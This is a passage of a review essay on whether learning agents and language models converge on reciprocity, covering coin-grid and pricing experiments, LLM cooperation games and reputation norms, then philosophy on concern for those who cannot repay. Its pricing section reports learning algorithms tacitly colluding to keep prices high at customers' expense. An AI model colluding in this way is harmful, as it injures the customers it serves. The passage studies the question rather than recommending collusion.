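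In a harder game, agents collect coins on a grid. Taking coins together produces the largest total but favours one player, and a more equal arrangement lets the other player sometimes take a coin alone. Stastny and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the total, others to reduce inequality as well, and a third kind that could switch between the two standards. They scored each pairing from 0, for complete failure, to 1, for the best possible result by at least one of the standards:

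| First agent's standard | Partner: largest total | Partner: less inequality | Partner: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score was 0.12 partly because agents mistook a different standard of fairness for cheating and punished it. The same two standards scored 0.92 with the roles reversed, presumably because only the disadvantaged player has a reason to take coins alone.

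Flexible agents, which accept either standard, avoided the breakdown but ended up following whichever one a stubborn partner insisted on. Their owners would therefore have a reason to make them stubborn too. The experiments support the suspicion that learners can agree on reciprocity without agreeing on how to share its benefits. They can't show which standard learners would most often reach on their own, because the researchers chose the standards in the coin game and, in the simpler game, discarded runs in which agents trained for the largest total learned the equal outcome instead.

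### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Two competing sellers cooperate when both keep their prices high. Each could gain by undercutting the other, but both do better if neither does, at their customers' expense. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that simple learning algorithms reach high prices without being told to collude. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both prices then returned to their earlier level. This looked like punishment followed by forgiveness, and many people took it as evidence that self-interested learners discover reciprocity.

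Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of algorithms. In the simulated market, the algorithms charged about 1.78 on average, two-thirds of the way from the competitive price of about 1.47 to the monopoly price of about 1.93. A forced price cut again led to a price war and recovery, and in 92% of pairs the seller that made the cut lost money by it.

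However, a forced price increase also set off a price war. In nine out of ten pairs, the two algorithms would return to the same pattern of prices from any starting point. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched algorithms from different pairs and stopped them from learning, the average price fell to about 1.53. When they put each algorithm against a seller that would keep its price high until undercut and then punish forever, 77% of the algorithms undercut it within four rounds.

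The high prices were also exploitable, since a seller that could calculate the best response to its partner's algorithm would have raised its profit by 17.5% on average. The algorithms didn't find these responses because they try new prices less often as they learn and eventually stop. Five pairs trained with Calvano's own stopping rule gave similar results, with a smaller possible gain of 10.4%.

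Learned reciprocity is therefore not the best explanation of high prices in this market. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that even simpler algorithms, which estimate demand from past sales and then set the price that looks best, can produce high prices without any threats. Other learned algorithms do punish deviations. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) describes one that returns to the competitive price after any deviation, which makes undercutting unprofitable.

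*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose after two local rivals both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This could mean that the programs learned to cooperate, but we would expect the same result if both stations had bought similar software. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) notes that sellers sharing one AI model can reach high prices simply because their prices move together.

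## Language models in cooperation games

Unlike the agents in the last section, language models are trained on a great deal of text about reciprocity, including step-by-step analyses of the prisoner's dilemma. When a model cooperates, it may simply be imitating that text.

Language models' cooperation has two other possible explanations. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word of a text. They then train it on examples of good answers, and later on rewards that often depend on which answers people prefer. This later training makes models helpful, and it could make them generous in games as well. Reasoning models are also rewarded for solving hard problems and write out their working before they answer, so they might cooperate because they have worked out that it benefits them. Only in this last case would language models add much to the evidence that learners find reciprocity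 for themselves, and one model could easily combine imitation, helpfulness and reasoning.

### Twenty-five models in the same games

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The prompts described the payoffs in words, labeled the options with neutral letters and usually specified that the game would last ten rounds. The models performed similarly in coordination games and in games that reward thinking several steps ahead, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

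These rates aren't strictly comparable. Sixteen mostly smaller models played one another as well as fixed strategies, while the nine strongest, including Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies such as tit for tat and constant defection. A model that returns help will seem more or less cooperative depending on its opponent. The first round avoids this problem because there are no earlier moves to respond to, and the models still differed greatly there. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated 99 to 100% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 87% and GPT-5 Nano less than 3%.

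| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Cooperates in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 3% |

Opus 4.6 plays something close to tit for tat. Gemini 3 Pro behaves more like grim trigger until the last round, when it always defects. People cooperate in 10 to 20% of final rounds. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may just not reason backwards from the end. It is also possible that only about 57% of the fixed opponents were still cooperating by round ten, and that Opus 4.6 kept reciprocating.

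Models that cooperated much at all usually did so more often after their partner cooperated than after their partner defected. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, did the reverse, cooperating 14% of the time after a partner's cooperation and 22% after a defection.

Overall cooperation rates depended heavily on the developer. The four strongest Anthropic models all fell between 69 and 71.5%. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate dropped from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 reached 48%. Google's fast models rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso attributes these differences to the training developers do after pretraining, which is plausible because they all pretrain on much the same text. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study, and because rates changed so much between versions, these results are a poor guide to how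 the newer models behave.

Some models also respond little to the conditions that make reciprocity worthwhile. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared play with a fixed partner to play with a new partner each round. People cooperated 56% of the time with fixed partners and only 28.5% with changing ones. No model's rate fell by more than 5 percentage points. Qwen cooperated in every round either way, and Phi cooperated more with changing partners than with fixed ones.

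Earlier models had looked more sophisticated in tournaments against classical strategies. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested models against 240 such strategies, and the models did at least as well as tit for tat. The models were nice, provocable and generous, which are nearly the traits Axelrod recommended.

Models may have a form of group loyalty too. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce models to cooperate. This could be favouritism, but it could also be good reasoning, since a player in the donation game whose partner is certain to make the same choice gets 2 by helping and 0 by refusing.

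### Public goods

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open models small enough to run on a single graphics card. Groups of four copies of a model played ten rounds of the public goods game. People typically start by contributing about half their money and end near 15%. Eight of the eleven models with enough data contributed close to the human average in the first round, but none did in the last. By then, only one model had reduced its contributions, and seven had raised theirs.

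People usually contribute more when they can punish one another. Among the models, the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of nine cases, by as much as 53% of the money each player had. Contributions fell most among the models that spent the most on punishment. So these models reproduced how people begin the game, which many texts describe, but not how people respond to one another.

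### Strategies that compete over generations

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing moves. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into code. Twelve agents, each with one of the three attitudes, then played matches of 1,000 rounds. Attitudes that earned more tended to spread until one had taken over.

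When the population began with four agents of each attitude and nobody made mistakes, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. It did best with GPT-5.4 Mini, winning 70% of the runs when the model had revised its own strategies. Among that model's unrevised strategies, cooperative ones always cooperated with one another but cooperated with aggressive ones only 2.6% of the time. The cooperative strategies averaged 2.3 points per round, and the aggressive ones averaged 1.1.

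The advantage disappeared when eight of the twelve agents were aggressive and each move had a 10% chance of flipping. Aggression won 52 to 77% of the runs, compared with the 67% expected from its initial share alone. Noise had hurt tit for tat in the same way.

This experiment shows that models can write effective reciprocators when asked, but not that they would choose to reciprocate. It also used the game with the most advice available to copy. Zúñiga Bolívar describes two related studies with contrasting results. Vallinder and Hughes found that, among models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sustained more cooperation over generations of a donation game than Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sustained more than GPT-4o. Willis and colleagues simulated hundreds of agents that copied one another's strategies and found that newer models produced worse group results than older ones.

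### Conventions among copies

In the naming game, agents meet in random pairs and each proposes a name for the same thing. In 2025 Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported that populations of language models settle on a shared name without any central authority, as groups of people do. Barrie and Törnberg objected that models which had read about the human experiments would produce the same results.

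Bin Tareaf tested twelve language models in groups of 24 agents, which chose from a list of ten names and remembered their last five meetings. Ten of the models formed conventions. In the five fastest models for which records survive, the agents agreed in each of the first twenty meetings, without negotiating, and always on the first name in the list. When each agent saw the list in its own random order, these models still converged on that name, but needed 75 to 129 meetings instead of 50. The agents therefore seem to have shared a preference for it from the start.

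Twenty-four copies of one model can't count as independent cases. Groups of language models also differ from groups of people in how large a minority it takes to change a convention. In a human experiment, a committed minority of 21 to 25% could overturn one. The threshold was 20% for two of the seven models for which Bin Tareaf could estimate it, and 30% or more for the other five.

### Models as judges of reputation

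Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, tested which reputation norms models apply. They gave 21 models, all now superseded, 43,200 short descriptions of one person helping or refusing to help another, who had a good or bad reputation, and asked whether the first person was good or bad. All but one model approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing to help them, as the leading eight norms require.

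The models disagreed about how to treat bad people. Most approved of helping them, but differed on refusal. Newer and larger versions tended to excuse it more, which moved them from image scoring towards simple standing. Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people who shared their opinions of one another and could give help worth five times what it took from the helper:

| Norm | Donors who become good | Cooperation |
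|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Those who help good people or refuse bad ones | 96% |
| Simple standing | All except those who refuse good people | 75% |
| Image scoring | All who help | 51% |
| Shunning | Only those who help good people | 24% |

Only Llama 3.3 70B's judgments were close to stern judging. Its judgments sustained the most cooperation when people shared their opinions, and almost none when they formed opinions separately. When Pires and colleagues told a subset of the models that the goal was to maximise cooperation, all of them moved towards image scoring, which works better when opinions are formed separately but supports only moderate cooperation.

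Later models had the same weakness in groups of three. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in the shared-pool game, using neutral labels for the two actions. Both models mostly approved of players who contributed and disapproved of those who didn't, regardless of the other players' reputations. Wei and colleagues then explained either the common features of the leading eight or the need to resist free-riders. The models became more willing to excuse players who held back when both of the others were bad. They only occasionally excused them when exactly one was bad, although stable cooperation in this game depends on that judgement. Judges like these would be too forgiving, and free-riders could exploit them.

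The models therefore agree that helping decent people is good, which is the most common judgement in human writing. They are unreliable on justified refusal, a subtler idea that people in experiments also apply inconsistently. This pattern fits imitation better than reasoning about which norms would last.

### What reasoning training does

Early studies suggested that reasoning makes models selfish. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) mixed two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, in repeated public goods games. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more by free-riding, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), players could join an institution that allowed sanctions. Reasoning models free-rode substantially more often than ordinary models, which hardly ever did.

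Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, offer a better explanation, which is that reasoning models follow incentives. Their agents played a donation game in which no pair met twice, with instructions to maximise their own long-term payoff. In one condition, recipients could also post a public message about the donor, in one of five tones. Without these messages, a self-interested player should always refuse. With them, universal help becomes an equilibrium for patient players, though universal refusal is one too. These are the results for six of the eight models:

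| Model | Kind | Cooperation without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

When the game had a known end, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, even with gossip, as the theory predicts, while some chat models kept helping. Cooperation also tended to rise with the discount factor, especially among reasoning models. The gossip was fairly hard to abuse. Two agents that always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else earned less than the honest agents under most models.

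This is some of the best evidence that models can reason their way to reciprocity, but the result seems to depend partly on human language. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents were given a shared meaning for the two digits. The payoffs also don't explain why the models chose universal help over universal refusal. The models may have predicted that others would help because their training data describes so many communities where gossip deters selfish behavior.

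Longer reasoning can also go wrong. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a model whose opponent was playing tit for tat. The model first considered that possibility, but its reasoning then focused on being punished and exploited, and it defected.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different when researchers change the game or the training:

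| Change | Imitation of text | Helpfulness from later training | Reasoning about payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names, same payoffs | Cooperation may collapse | Little change | No change |
| New payoffs, same names | No change | Little change | Choices follow the payoffs |
| No later training | Cooperation remains | Cooperation disappears | Depends on ability |
| No moral or game-theoretic text | Cooperation disappears | Cooperation remains | Cooperation remains where it pays |

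In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), four open models from 2024 played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The three larger models cooperated in every round when the actions were named "Cooperate" and "Defect", but their rates fell to 52%, 36% and 47% when the same actions were named "Circle" and "Square". The smallest model cooperated 2% of the time with the familiar names and 72% with the new ones, so its apparently rational defection also depended on the wording.

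Newer models depend less on these words. Affonso's prompts used neutral letters, and the Claude models still cooperated in nearly every first round. Neutral names may not hide the game, though. The study of reasoning traces found signs in the model's internal activity, such as the recurring word "strategy", that it recognised an economic game. But Bin Tareaf found that a model's ability to name the experiment did not predict its behaviour. Irrelevant details mattered much more. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, which no account based on payoffs can explain.

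Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that a responder who refused an offer would get 40 points out of 100. A responder who wants points should then refuse any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models did so reliably, and it was the only one with reasoning training. Another, Qwen3-32B, refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was close to the one researchers usually report for people. A third accepted offers of 10 every time.

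In another variant, cooperation was the better choice in every round of the prisoner's dilemma. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds. It had nothing to gain by defecting, and seems to have copied how people play a different game.

**Unfamiliar games.** Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 random games with neutral names, six of them social dilemmas. The three models that had always cooperated in the familiar game cooperated between 0 and 39% of the time in these six. Across all 48 games, the best of the four models came close to an equilibrium in 42%, and the worst in none. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports perfect accuracy on textbook games and a sharp drop on newly generated ones. Showing the model solved examples lowered its success on two-by-two games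 from 34% to 10%. Much stronger models now exist, so these failures are weak evidence about what current models can work out.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) gives three arguments that the models reason about their choices. They face situations that nobody has written about, especially when playing other models. Their styles differ even though they were presumably trained on the same literature. Their written explanations also adapt to the opponent. The first argument is reasonable. But we would also expect different styles if developers' later training differed, and a model's explanation may not describe what produced its choice.

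In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three stages of training in seven families of small open models. Copies of each model played 200 rounds of several dilemmas. They were told that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and they could see the last 40 rounds. In a three-player donation game, base models cooperated about 54% of the time. Models trained on example answers cooperated 13 to 16% of the time, and those trained further on preferences or rewards cooperated 9 to 12% of the time. Helpfulness training therefore does not explain cooperation in these families, because it made models cooperate less.

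The base models' 54% cooperation rate may not reflect kindness, however. It barely changed whether the total benefit of helping was 2.4 times what the helper gave up or only 1.1 times, so their choices look close to random. The later-trained models responded more to payoffs in the public goods game. When the contributor's own return on each unit fell from 0.8 to 0.4, they reduced their contributions by about 10 percentage points, while base models reduced theirs by 3. But even the later-trained models did not reason consistently. Across all three stages, models in the donation game cooperated 61% of the time when told that the round was the last, and 64% when told that another was almost certain.

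Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that a base model already tended to cooperate, and that instruction training only adjusted this tendency. This supports the view that the tendency originally comes from imitation. Affonso's results suggest that later training greatly raises or lowers cooperation.

Later training also changed how models respond to history. Liu and colleagues found that showing models 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 8 points in models trained on examples and 11 in models that had completed the final stage of training, but by only 1 in base models. If both players stop helping after a refusal and neither readily starts again, a longer record gives them more to react to. *The Memory Curse* (2026) had found similar declines, though not in every model. GPT-OSS-120B earned 200 points in the prisoner's dilemma whether it saw one past round or 80.

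Moral ideas are hard to remove from a model's training data because they appear in novels, laws and letters as well as philosophy. Game theory is easier to remove. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model whose pretraining text ends in that year, decades before anyone devised the prisoner's dilemma. If such a model reciprocated in a repeated dilemma, it could not have learned to do so from Axelrod, though it might still be following the proverbs of its time.

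The nearest published comparison, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), put moral survey questions to a modern model and to one trained on text up to 1930. People's predictions of the answers were significantly closer to the modern model's. This suggests that a model's moral views reflect the period its training text comes from, but it doesn't show how either model would play a cooperation game.

The evidence on reward training without instructions to cooperate is only partial. Liu and colleagues followed one model family, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages of training. A stage that rewarded the model for following instructions raised its cooperation in both single-round and repeated games, although that stage did not reward cooperation itself. *Equilibrium Residuals* describes training a model on newly generated payoffs at every step so that it can't memorise answers, but the goal was to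 find equilibria of single-round games.

A more direct test would reward a language model only for its own points in repeated games against varied partners. Small agents trained without human text learned to cooperate under those conditions. A language model that did the same might only be returning to habits learned from human text, so researchers would need to repeat the training with a model whose text ends in 1913, and ideally with one whose text contains as little as possible about favours and debts.

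## Concern for those who cannot return a favour

In nearly every mechanism described so far, someone who refuses to help loses something later, because the victim retaliates, leaves or tells others. An infant who will live only a few weeks, an adult with a severe lifelong disability, a farmed pig and a person who will be born in 2300 can do little or none of this and have almost nothing to offer in exchange for help. If people care about them anyway, the prospect of a returned favour can't be the direct reason.

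### Hume's weaker creatures

David Hume discusses the problem in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He argues that the rules of justice, by which he mainly means rules about property and promises, exist because they are useful. If everyone had more than enough of everything, nobody would think of property. Shipwreck survivors may seize whatever keeps them alive, and a man among ruffians may arm himself with any sword he finds, whoever owns it.

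Hume imagines a species that lives among humans and is rational but too weak in body and mind to resist us or ever "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain us. They would own things only for as long as we allowed it.

This, he says, is plainly our situation with regard to animals. He adds that Europeans were tempted to imagine they stood in the same relation to the native peoples of America, and threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. In many nations men had reduced women to a similar slavery, though he thought women could usually win a share of the rights by charm. So on his account, women get rights and animals do not because women, unlike animals, have some influence over men.

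Hume did, however, regard the duties of humanity as binding. The economist Robert Sugden (2021) points out that in Hume's earlier *Treatise* a father has a duty to look after his children, and a rich man has a moral obligation to share with those in need. British law at the time required every parish to support its destitute from local property taxes. On Sugden's reading, duties of humanity can be as strict as duties of justice, but they arise from different feelings. Sympathy is enough to make people care for a helpless child, whereas they approve of paying debts only because they see the value of the general rule. For Hume, then, morality came from sympathy as well as from cooperation.

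### What the weaker side can get

Bargaining theory gives much the same result as Hume's example. Suppose two parties can share 100 units if they agree. If they fight instead, the stronger gets 90, the weaker gets nothing, and the other 10 are destroyed. Agreement therefore saves 10 units. If they split those evenly, the stronger ends up with 95 and the weaker with 5. If the stronger could take all 100 without a fight, there would be no gain to split and the weaker would get nothing.

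In general, if the stronger side can take t units, the weaker side gets (100 − t)/2. The formula doesn't include the weaker side's needs. If the weaker side could burn 20 of the units before the stronger side seized them, t would fall from 90 to 70 and the weaker side's share would rise from 5 to 15. This kind of bargainer gives more to those who can cause more trouble.

People who cause no trouble can still reduce what others receive. Suppose nine people each produce 10 units and a tenth produces none. If all ten share equally, each gets 9, whereas the nine would get 10 each if they excluded the tenth. Even if the tenth produced 6, equal shares would be 9.6, so the nine would still do better without the tenth.

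Future generations are in the weakest position, because people today can use up a resource and nobody in 2300 can do anything about it. Overlapping lives help a little, since parents who expect their children to support them in old age have a reason to educate them and maintain the roads. But these exchanges do nothing to prevent harm that begins only after everyone involved is dead, such as a waste store that leaks in three centuries.

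### Gauthier's bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from bargaining among self-interested people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains how. Someone who becomes disposed to keep agreements with others of the same disposition can win their trust and share the benefits of cooperation. The moral rules are those on which such people would agree, each comparing what they concede with the most they could have hoped for. (With two parties, this comes to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.)

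Gauthier added a proviso that parties cannot bring to the bargain anything they gained by making others worse off. Suppose the stronger party would produce 50 units if left alone, and the weaker 10. If they bargain from there and split the 40 units of gain equally, they end with 70 and 30, whereas the weaker got only 5 without the proviso. But a stronger party who can take 90 has no selfish reason to start from 50. Vanderschraaf, another philosopher in this tradition, accuses Gauthier of building too much morality into the starting point.

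Gauthier admitted, in a passage that Sugden quotes, that even with the proviso, animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". They are excluded because the people inside would gain nothing by admitting them. Their inability to sign a contract is irrelevant because, as Eggers notes, the contract is purely hypothetical and nobody signs it.

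A morality of this kind does condemn some exclusions. The philosophers Carole Pateman and Charles Mills describe the subjection of women and of non-white people as the result of real, often tacit, agreements among men and among whites. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that these agreements would be irrational under a contract of Gauthier's kind, because the people they excluded were able to cooperate. But applied to slavery, this objection rests on what the slaves could have contributed as free partners, so it wouldn't cover anyone who could contribute nothing.

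### Reciprocity or need

In 1990 the philosopher Allen Buchanan called the view that justice is owed only to those who can help or harm us "justice as self-interested reciprocity". He contrasted it with subject-centred justice, in which a being's claims depend on its own features, such as its needs, not on its usefulness or power to retaliate.

Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, recounts an intermediate position proposed by Allan Gibbard, in which people may treat well those who treat them well on principle, without calculating the benefit. Brian Barry answered that such people would still be returning like for like, which leaves out those who have nothing to return.

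In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned the problem into a general objection to social contract theories. According to *The Hedgehog Review* (2007), she identifies three assumptions behind these theories: the parties are rational and roughly equal in power and resources, justice is owed to those who make the contract, and the purpose of cooperating is mutual advantage. On these assumptions, neither disabled people nor animals are owed justice.

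John Rawls's theory, the best-known modern contract theory, has this problem even though his parties choose principles from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own talents or position. They do know that they will be "fully cooperating" members of society throughout their adult lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) explains that they therefore have no selfish reason to support including people they know they won't turn out to be. Henry Richardson proposed dropping the assumption, but Nussbaum replied that without rough equality and reciprocity the theory would hardly be a contract theory any longer. Animals pose the same difficulty. *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter by Peter Carruthers, assumes for simplicity that no animal is a rational agent in the sense the theory requires. Rational agents choosing rules for themselves would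 then know that they can't turn out to be animals.

Lister defends reciprocity by distinguishing people who are unable to contribute from people who are unwilling. Someone who could do their part but refuses fails to treat others as equals, while a severely disabled person who cannot contribute shows no such disrespect. This fits ordinary moral judgement well, because people already have to tell accidents from choices when they judge someone's failure to help, and excusing inability is a small extension of that. But although the distinction explains why it would be unfair to blame such a person, it gives a purely self-interested learner no reason to contribute to their care.

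### Insurance

Anyone may have an accident or grow old, so even selfish people have a reason to support those who can't work. The philosopher Lawrence Becker argued in 2005 that hard bargainers would agree to a social insurance scheme for this purpose.

The difficulty with insurance is the premium. Suppose care costs 100 units per person, five people in a hundred already need it for life, and each of the other 95 has a 2% chance of needing it. Insuring everybody costs 690 units on average, or 6.9 each. The 95 could insure only themselves for 2 each, and if they are selfish and know they are healthy when they bargain, they will. Selfish bargainers would accept equal premiums only if they didn't yet know which group they were in.

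Peter Vanderschraaf's *Strategic Justice* (2019) models shared vulnerability as a repeated game, which Eriksson's *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (2022) explains and criticises. People meet in changing pairs, and one person, the provider, has a good to divide with the other, the recipient. An active recipient can destroy the good by rejecting the offer, while an inactive one can do nothing. Roles change from round to round. Under Vanderschraaf's norm, a person becomes guilty by giving an innocent person less than half. Providers give half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty, and active recipients reject any offer from a guilty provider.

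Sharing with inactive people can benefit everyone here if a first helping is worth more than a second. Suppose half of the good is worth 0.71 to its owner when the whole is worth 1 (0.71 is roughly the square root of one half). A provider who shares then gives up 0.29, and an inactive person who receives half gains 0.71. Take the least favourable case, someone who meets only inactive people whenever they are a provider. If they are themselves inactive for a fraction λ of the time, they come out ahead when

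0.71λ > 0.29(1 − λ),

or λ > 0.29. This agrees with the threshold of 0.2929 that Eriksson reports from Vanderschraaf's analysis.

Eriksson objects that contributors can do better still by sharing with everyone who is sometimes inactive but not with those who always will be. The permanently inactive are usually easy to identify, and a provider loses 0.29 in each meeting with one of them and gets nothing back. A system of punishment could enforce sharing with them too, but she notes that the right punishments can sustain almost any behaviour, as Boyd and Richerson had found. She sees no reason for selfish people to set up that particular system.

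*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* usefully separates the objection that such a system cannot protect the vulnerable from the objection that it might protect them but need not. Vanderschraaf's game answers the first. The second is the one that matters for convergence, because showing that some groups of learners could sustain a norm does not show that most would find it.

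### Usefulness in other forms

Some people who seem to have nothing to offer would contribute a good deal if society were arranged differently. Someone who can't walk is much less disabled in a town with ramps. Stephen Hawking, one of Eriksson's examples, had a severe physical disability and made great contributions to physics. Selfish contributors would pay for a ramp whenever the extra work it made possible was worth more than the ramp cost. That would bring in many people, but Eriksson points out that it would still exclude anyone whose rehabilitation cost more than they could later produce.

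Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis suggest that severely disabled people contribute by trusting those who look after them, because a trusting society spends less on enforcing its agreements. Eriksson replies that other people can supply trust too, and that disabled people vary in temperament like everybody else. She also doubts that love can serve as the contribution. It seems wrong that a person's food should depend on how loved they can make a carer feel, and the carer could abuse them without losing anything.

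### A good name

Under indirect reciprocity, third parties reward the donor, so it doesn't matter whether the recipient can repay. A paralysed neighbour who never acts as a donor does nothing to lose his good name. If the village considers him good to begin with, helping him is worthwhile for everyone, at least while others are watching.

But the village could just as well treat him as outside the system, so that refusing him would not damage anyone's reputation. Nothing in the models rules this out, and the contributors would save what they now spend on him.

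Generosity towards the helpless may also be a signal. If Ann looks after a stray dog, others may infer that she would be kind to them even when it didn't benefit her, and choose her as a partner. They would have a similar reason to be wary of someone who kicks a dog. This explanation predicts that people will be kinder when others can see them. It is much less convincing for gifts that donors conceal, or for decades of caring for a relative in private.

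### Parental care

Human infants are helpless for years, and parents who ignored them left few descendants. Natural selection therefore gave people strong feelings towards the small and dependent. These feelings seem to respond to crying, a round face or visible distress, not to an estimate of the creature's future worth. If so, they would also respond to a dying infant, a disabled stranger or a puppy, none of whom will pass on the parent's genes.

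Much of the concern for those who cannot return a favour plausibly comes from parental care, which Hume placed among the natural virtues, which need no useful rule to support them. If so, we should expect the concern to be patchy. Parents love their disabled children, but Eriksson asks who will love those children when the parents are dead.

Contracts can extend the reach of such affection. The philosopher Andrew Cohen imagines that Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she also respects his dog, Rosko. If Jane gains 3 from the agreement and loses 1 by sparing Rosko, she will accept, and she then has a duty to Rosko himself. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that contractarianism can require decent treatment for many animals through such agreements. But Rosko's protection depends on Bob, so a rat that nobody loves gets none, and people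 may well agree to protect dogs while continuing to eat pigs.

### Rules that outgrow their purpose

Sugden's explanation begins with some British working-class communities before the welfare state, where workers took up a collection when one of them fell ill. In his model, workers who contribute keep their good standing, and only those in good standing get help.

Suppose eleven workers share a sickness fund. A different worker falls ill each week, and each of the others pays 1, which is worth 3 to the sick worker. Over eleven weeks everyone receives 30 and pays 10, a gain of 20. Now suppose that one of the eleven can never contribute. If the fund helps him, each of the other ten receives 27 and pays 10, a gain of 17. If it leaves him out, each receives 27 and pays 9, a gain of 18. Including him therefore leaves each contributor worse off, but only by 1. Even if the fund helped six workers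 who could never pay, each of the five contributors would still gain 2.

Sugden thinks ordinary psychology can easily explain how a rule of mutual aid widens to include people who can't contribute. People who are used to the rule "everyone who isn't sick should contribute" will readily add "if they can". They may also find it inhumane to shut out a workmate who can't meet the entry requirement through no fault of their own. Once the wider rule is in place, anyone who breaks it loses standing, so self-interest supports it too.

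This reply is the most promising because it needs so little kindness to get started. When people cooperate, they give up little by being generous, so a small amount of sympathy or a habit of stating rules in general terms is enough to extend help to those who cannot return it. But cooperation doesn't supply the sympathy, and the exclusive fund, which gains its members 18, is just as stable. The argument also applies better to workmates than to animals or future people. Hume described justice spreading from families to societies, and then to all the societies that deal with one another, as people discover how useful it is, but that expansion stops at those with whom no dealings are possible.

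### Do people really care?

The oldest evidence comes from skeletons. A Neanderthal man from Shanidar Cave in Iraq had lost the use of his right arm and was probably blind in one eye, but he survived for many years after his injuries healed. In 2011, Lorna Tilley and Marc Oxenham described a young man who lived about 4,000 years ago at Man Bac in Vietnam. He was paralysed from the waist down and had little use of his arms. He lived for about ten years in that condition, so others must have fed, cleaned and moved him.

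In 1991 the anthropologist Katherine Dettwyler warned against inferring compassion from bones. A person's survival doesn't show why others helped, or whether the person gave something in return, such as knowledge, company or childminding. The Man Bac case partly resolves the second doubt but not the first. The skeletal record is also biased towards evidence of care, because an abandoned infant leaves a tiny skeleton that seldom lasts and that few would recognise as a sign of abandonment. Care for the helpless is evidently ancient, but it was far from universal. In the 1980s, Martin Daly and Margo Wilson surveyed ethnographic reports from 60 societies, and in about a third of them found descriptions of people killing infants who were born deformed or very ill.

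Surveys measure attitudes, and it is easier to express concern than to provide care. In 2023 Kelly Kirkland and colleagues compared 36 countries by the size of people's moral circles, meaning the range of beings they consider worthy of moral concern. The circles were smaller where people trusted others less and where they perceived more economic inequality and a breakdown of society. The link with trust suggests that concern for outsiders may be related to cooperation, but the data are correlational, and a secure life might increase both trust and concern.

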